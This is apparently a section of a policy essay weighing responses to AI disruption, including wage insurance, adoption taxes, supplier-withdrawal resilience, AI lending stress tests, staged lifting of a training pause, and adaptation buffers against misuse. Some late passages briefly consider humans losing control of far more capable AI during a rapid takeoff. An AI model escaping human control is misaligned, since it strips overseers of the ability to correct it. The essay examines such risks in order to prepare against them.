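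Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. An American scheme paid workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade up to half the difference between their old and new wages, for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $40,000 could receive up to $10,000 a year, subject to the scheme's limits.

Ben Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested the scheme by comparing workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young, in a sample of 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) reports that eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four years. They also earned over $18,000 more over four years, not counting the subsidy. The scheme paid for itself through extra tax revenue and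 lower spending on unemployment benefits.

These results are unusually good, and they may not carry over to AI. Anthropic calls the evidence from Canada and Germany less encouraging. In a larger scheme, employers might offer lower wages, knowing the government will make up part of the difference. The American scheme got people back to work sooner but had little effect on whether they changed industry, and a clerk who takes another clerical job may soon lose that one to AI as well.

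A tax on adoption works earlier, by giving the clerk more years before the first job disappears. Lehr and Restrepo's estimates put the best rate at roughly 7.5 to 10 percent for a decade, but they don't settle what to tax. A 10 percent tax on every bill for AI services would be simple to collect, but it would raise the price of a nurse's note-taking assistant as well as the price of software that replaces a clerk. A firm running a freely available model on its own computers would pay no tax.

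Tax credits for keeping staff avoid those problems but waste money on jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees plans to dismiss 50. If a credit of 5,000 dollars per employee persuades it to keep everyone, the government spends 5 million dollars, or 100,000 for each job saved. Anthropic proposes narrower credits, for firms that move workers into substantially different roles, but warns of fraud and of propping up unproductive firms.

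The timing of Anthropic's proposals is a bigger weakness. Anthropic would support rules that limit how fast firms replace workers once unemployment reaches about 10 percent, as long as every firm has to follow them. Lehr and Restrepo's tax has most of its benefit in the first decade, while workers are still trying to leave. A government that waited for 10 percent unemployment could miss much of that decade.

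Some American states have banned certain uses of AI. In 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but warn that preserving the status quo can become a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Giving such bans an expiry date would help, because legislators would have to justify renewing them.

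### Staying able to work without AI

A contract can require six months' notice, which could prevent any backlog in the backlog example. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further for banks and insurers. Since January 2025, it has required them to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year.

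But a bankrupt supplier can't honour a notice period, and export controls can override one. A stronger contract would require the supplier to set aside enough money to run the model for six months, or to leave a copy with a third party that has the chips and the legal right to run it.

A second supplier protects an office only against problems that the two suppliers don't share. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance a year of disappearing for good. If their problems are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04 percent. If half of each supplier's risk comes from something that would stop both, such as a new law, that chance rises to about 1 percent.

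The second supplier can also make things worse. Managers who feel safe may let AI take over all 100 of an office's daily cases instead of 60. If both suppliers then disappear, and the office still regains capacity for 10 more daily cases each month, the backlog reaches 16,500 cases instead of 6,300. The second supplier halves the chance of a complete loss, but the resulting backlog is 2.6 times as large, so the expected backlog rises by about 30 percent.

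Keeping staff in practice costs money every year. Suppose staff in the same office take back 10 of the AI's 60 daily cases. At 2 dollars a case, that costs 7,200 dollars a year. If the practice also keeps staff skilled enough to increase their daily output by 10 cases each month after a sudden withdrawal, instead of 5, the backlog is 4,500 cases instead of 11,700. At 20 dollars for each delayed case, the office saves 144,000 dollars.

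The practice is worth its cost only if the chance of such a withdrawal is above 5 percent a year (7,200 / 144,000). Many offices would be right to skip it. Practice is much easier to justify for a hospital where each delay costs 200 dollars, because the threshold is then 0.5 percent.

Airlines have dealt with this problem the longest. American airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days to stay qualified. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in handling errors.

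In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation in stages. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. Many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. An insurer's clerks might likewise still write good letters but be worse at noticing that a claim makes no sense. They should practise on whole cases, including the decisions.

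It is harder to show that the aviation rules work. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not easily tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. A regulator that wanted doctors to keep their skills would need to record how many cases each doctor handled without AI, and how well.

Drills can reveal problems that practice misses. A hospital could switch off its AI for a day and find that nobody knows where the paper forms are, or that half the passwords have expired. But a one-day drill, like a short outage, is poor evidence of how the hospital would cope in the third month of a real withdrawal. A manager who treats it as proof of safety may cut the remaining staff.

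### Stress tests and limits on borrowing

A financial stress test estimates whether a lender would survive a specified disaster. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about 75 billion dollars. A test for an AI bust might assume that AI revenue is 30 percent below forecast, that developers can raise no new money for a year, and that used chips lose half their resale value.

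The test would have to follow the connections between companies. A fund may think it has spread its risk by lending to three data-centre builders, although all three rent to the same AI developer. The Bank for International Settlements' warnings concern private credit as well as banks, so regulators would need loan records from investment funds too.

A borrowing limit reduces the damage even if nobody predicts the disaster. Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion dollars and loses 35 percent of its value in a bust. A lender that financed 90 percent of the cost can lose 250 million dollars, while one that financed 60 percent loses nothing if it can sell the data centre for its new value.

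The limit also slows construction. A builder with 1.2 billion dollars of its own could start 12 such data centres if it had to pay for 10 percent of each, but only three if it had to pay for 40 percent. Some of the other nine would have been useful. Regulators could also require lenders to commit the whole loan before work starts, so that a lender can't leave a builder unable to finish by refusing the last instalment.

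After the falls in AI shares in late 2026, a strict limit on existing loans could cause the sudden stop it was meant to soften. Regulators could instead apply a limit only to new projects and tighten it over several years.

Stress tests have failed badly before. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, kept passing their regulator's test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated its model and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. An AI stress test could fail in the same way if it relied on chip resale prices from a shortage.

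### Agreeing how to lift a pause

PauseAI wants governments to say in advance what would allow development to resume. Governments would also have to agree on how fast it resumes. In the earlier example, a two-year halt to training left a 225-fold overhang. A treaty could divide that into four equal steps of about 3.9-fold, each equal to six months of ordinary progress.

The limit on training runs would have to start well below the size of runs before the pause. Methods would have improved 36-fold during the pause, so a run of the old size would exceed the first two steps combined. To keep the first step to 3.9-fold, the treaty would have to limit runs to about 11 percent of their old size (3.9 / 36). The next three limits would be 42, 161 and 625 percent of the old size. If methods kept improving while the limits rose, regulators would have to set lower limits.

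Each step could depend on test results instead of a date, like the off-triggers for unemployment benefits. Outside evaluators would test the newest models for dangerous abilities and check that developers' safeguards worked. If a model failed, the limit would stay where it was. To prevent the pause from becoming permanent through neglect, the treaty could require regulators to run the tests by a fixed deadline and publish the results.

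Companies with idle chips would push to skip steps, which is one reason to settle the terms before a pause begins. Nobody has tried restarting training in steps after a halt. The nearest experience is staged release, in which a developer gradually gives more people access to a finished model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, but that only controlled who could use the model and did not limit what the company could build.

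### Using the time before dangerous abilities spread

Staged release can also give people time to protect themselves against misuse. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and ends when criminals and terrorists can get hold of that ability.

Suppose evaluators find in January 2027 that AI will soon be able to break into most hospital networks, and expect freely available models to be able to do so by July 2028. Hospitals then have 18 months to secure their networks. If they need 24, they will be exposed for six months. Developers could prevent this by delaying the release of those models by six months, and evaluators could have prevented it by spotting the ability six months earlier.

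Toner supports short delays but thinks permanent restriction would fail. An AI ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If building a bomb took less uranium each year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even with real uranium, enforcing restrictions has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

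In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort possible defences by when they act. Against cyberattacks on a power grid, countries could agree to track down and prosecute attackers, companies could use AI to find and repair security flaws, and hospitals could keep backup power while cities rehearse restarting the grid. These are illustrations, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well they would work. They also note that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm.

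Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so neither making models safe nor restricting access can be enough. RAND (2026) similarly recommends resilience as the central goal of AI policy. But Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society can no longer reliably absorb new technologies, because people find destructive uses more easily than constructive ones and institutions need time to catch up. If they are right, spending on resilience will achieve less than Kapoor and colleagues hope, and slowing AI down becomes more attractive.

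### If takeoff takes weeks

Most of these measures are useless in a takeoff that lasts only weeks. Wage insurance pays out over two years, an adoption tax works over a decade, and a retraining course would still be enrolling students when the takeoff ended. Notice periods and borrowing limits wouldn't help either. Even Sahm's rule might miss the takeoff, because it relies on unemployment figures that come out once a month.

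Anthropic also proposes investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age Americans. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only $1,145 in two years. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts wouldn't cushion near-term job losses.

A measure meant for a takeoff that lasts only weeks has to be ready beforehand and work within hours. Officials would need to know who may order a data centre to shut down, and its staff would need to have rehearsed the shutdown. Power companies and hospitals would need to run without AI for as long as the shutdown lasted, which is why practice and drills get some credit in the table.

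Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of a model that fails tests in four areas, including loss of control and automated AI research. That power would come too late if the takeoff happened inside a company before any release, so it would have to cover training and internal use as well.

None of this would help much if people had already lost control of AI far more capable than they are. Toner doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against that danger as against misuse, because people have no experience of losing control in this way. But limits on the pace of development could prevent takeoff from happening within weeks.

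### Two ways to spend the same budget

Suppose AI is about to replace 100,000 clerks over two years. Other occupations can take only 20,000 of them a year, because training courses have only that many places. The government can afford either to pay employers to keep clerks longer, which would spread the losses over four years, or to add another 20,000 training places a year, but not both.

If it does neither, 50,000 clerks lose their jobs each year and 20,000 find new work, so 60,000 are out of work after two years. The last of them finds a job after five years. In total, the clerks spend 150,000 years out of work.

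| Plan | Total years without work |
|---|---|
| Neither | 150,000 |
| Pay employers to spread the losses over four years | 50,000 |
| Extra training places, open at once | 25,000 |
| Extra training places, open after one year | 70,000 |
| Extra training places, open after two years | 105,000 |

If the places take a year to open, slowing the change is the better plan if it works. It could fail because employers take the money for clerks they would have kept anyway, or because they lose business to foreign rivals that automate at full speed. If slowing works with probability s and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected wait is 150,000 − 100,000s years, which is less than 70,000 only if s is above 80 percent. If the places take two years to open, 45 percent is enough.

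When change is much faster, opening training places helps more than slowing the change. If all the clerks lost their jobs within ten weeks, spreading the losses over twenty weeks would reduce the total wait by only 4 percent, while training places that opened a year later would reduce it by about a third.

But the choice depends most on whether the clerks have other work to go to, because the extra places help only if they lead to jobs that AI won't soon take. If there are no such jobs, slowing the change is the better plan even if it has a poor chance of working, since slowing still gives the average clerk one more year of wages.

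This comparison leaves out the risk of losing control of AI. Paying employers to keep clerks slows the use of AI but doesn't stop anyone from training a stronger model. Someone who worries mainly about losing control would spend the money on pacing AI development instead.

For the clerks, the evidence so far favours training places. Fortune reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, and that there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. Some of those openings will be in work that a clerk can't easily learn. If openings became scarce while unemployment rose, the government should move its money from training to income support and slowing adoption.
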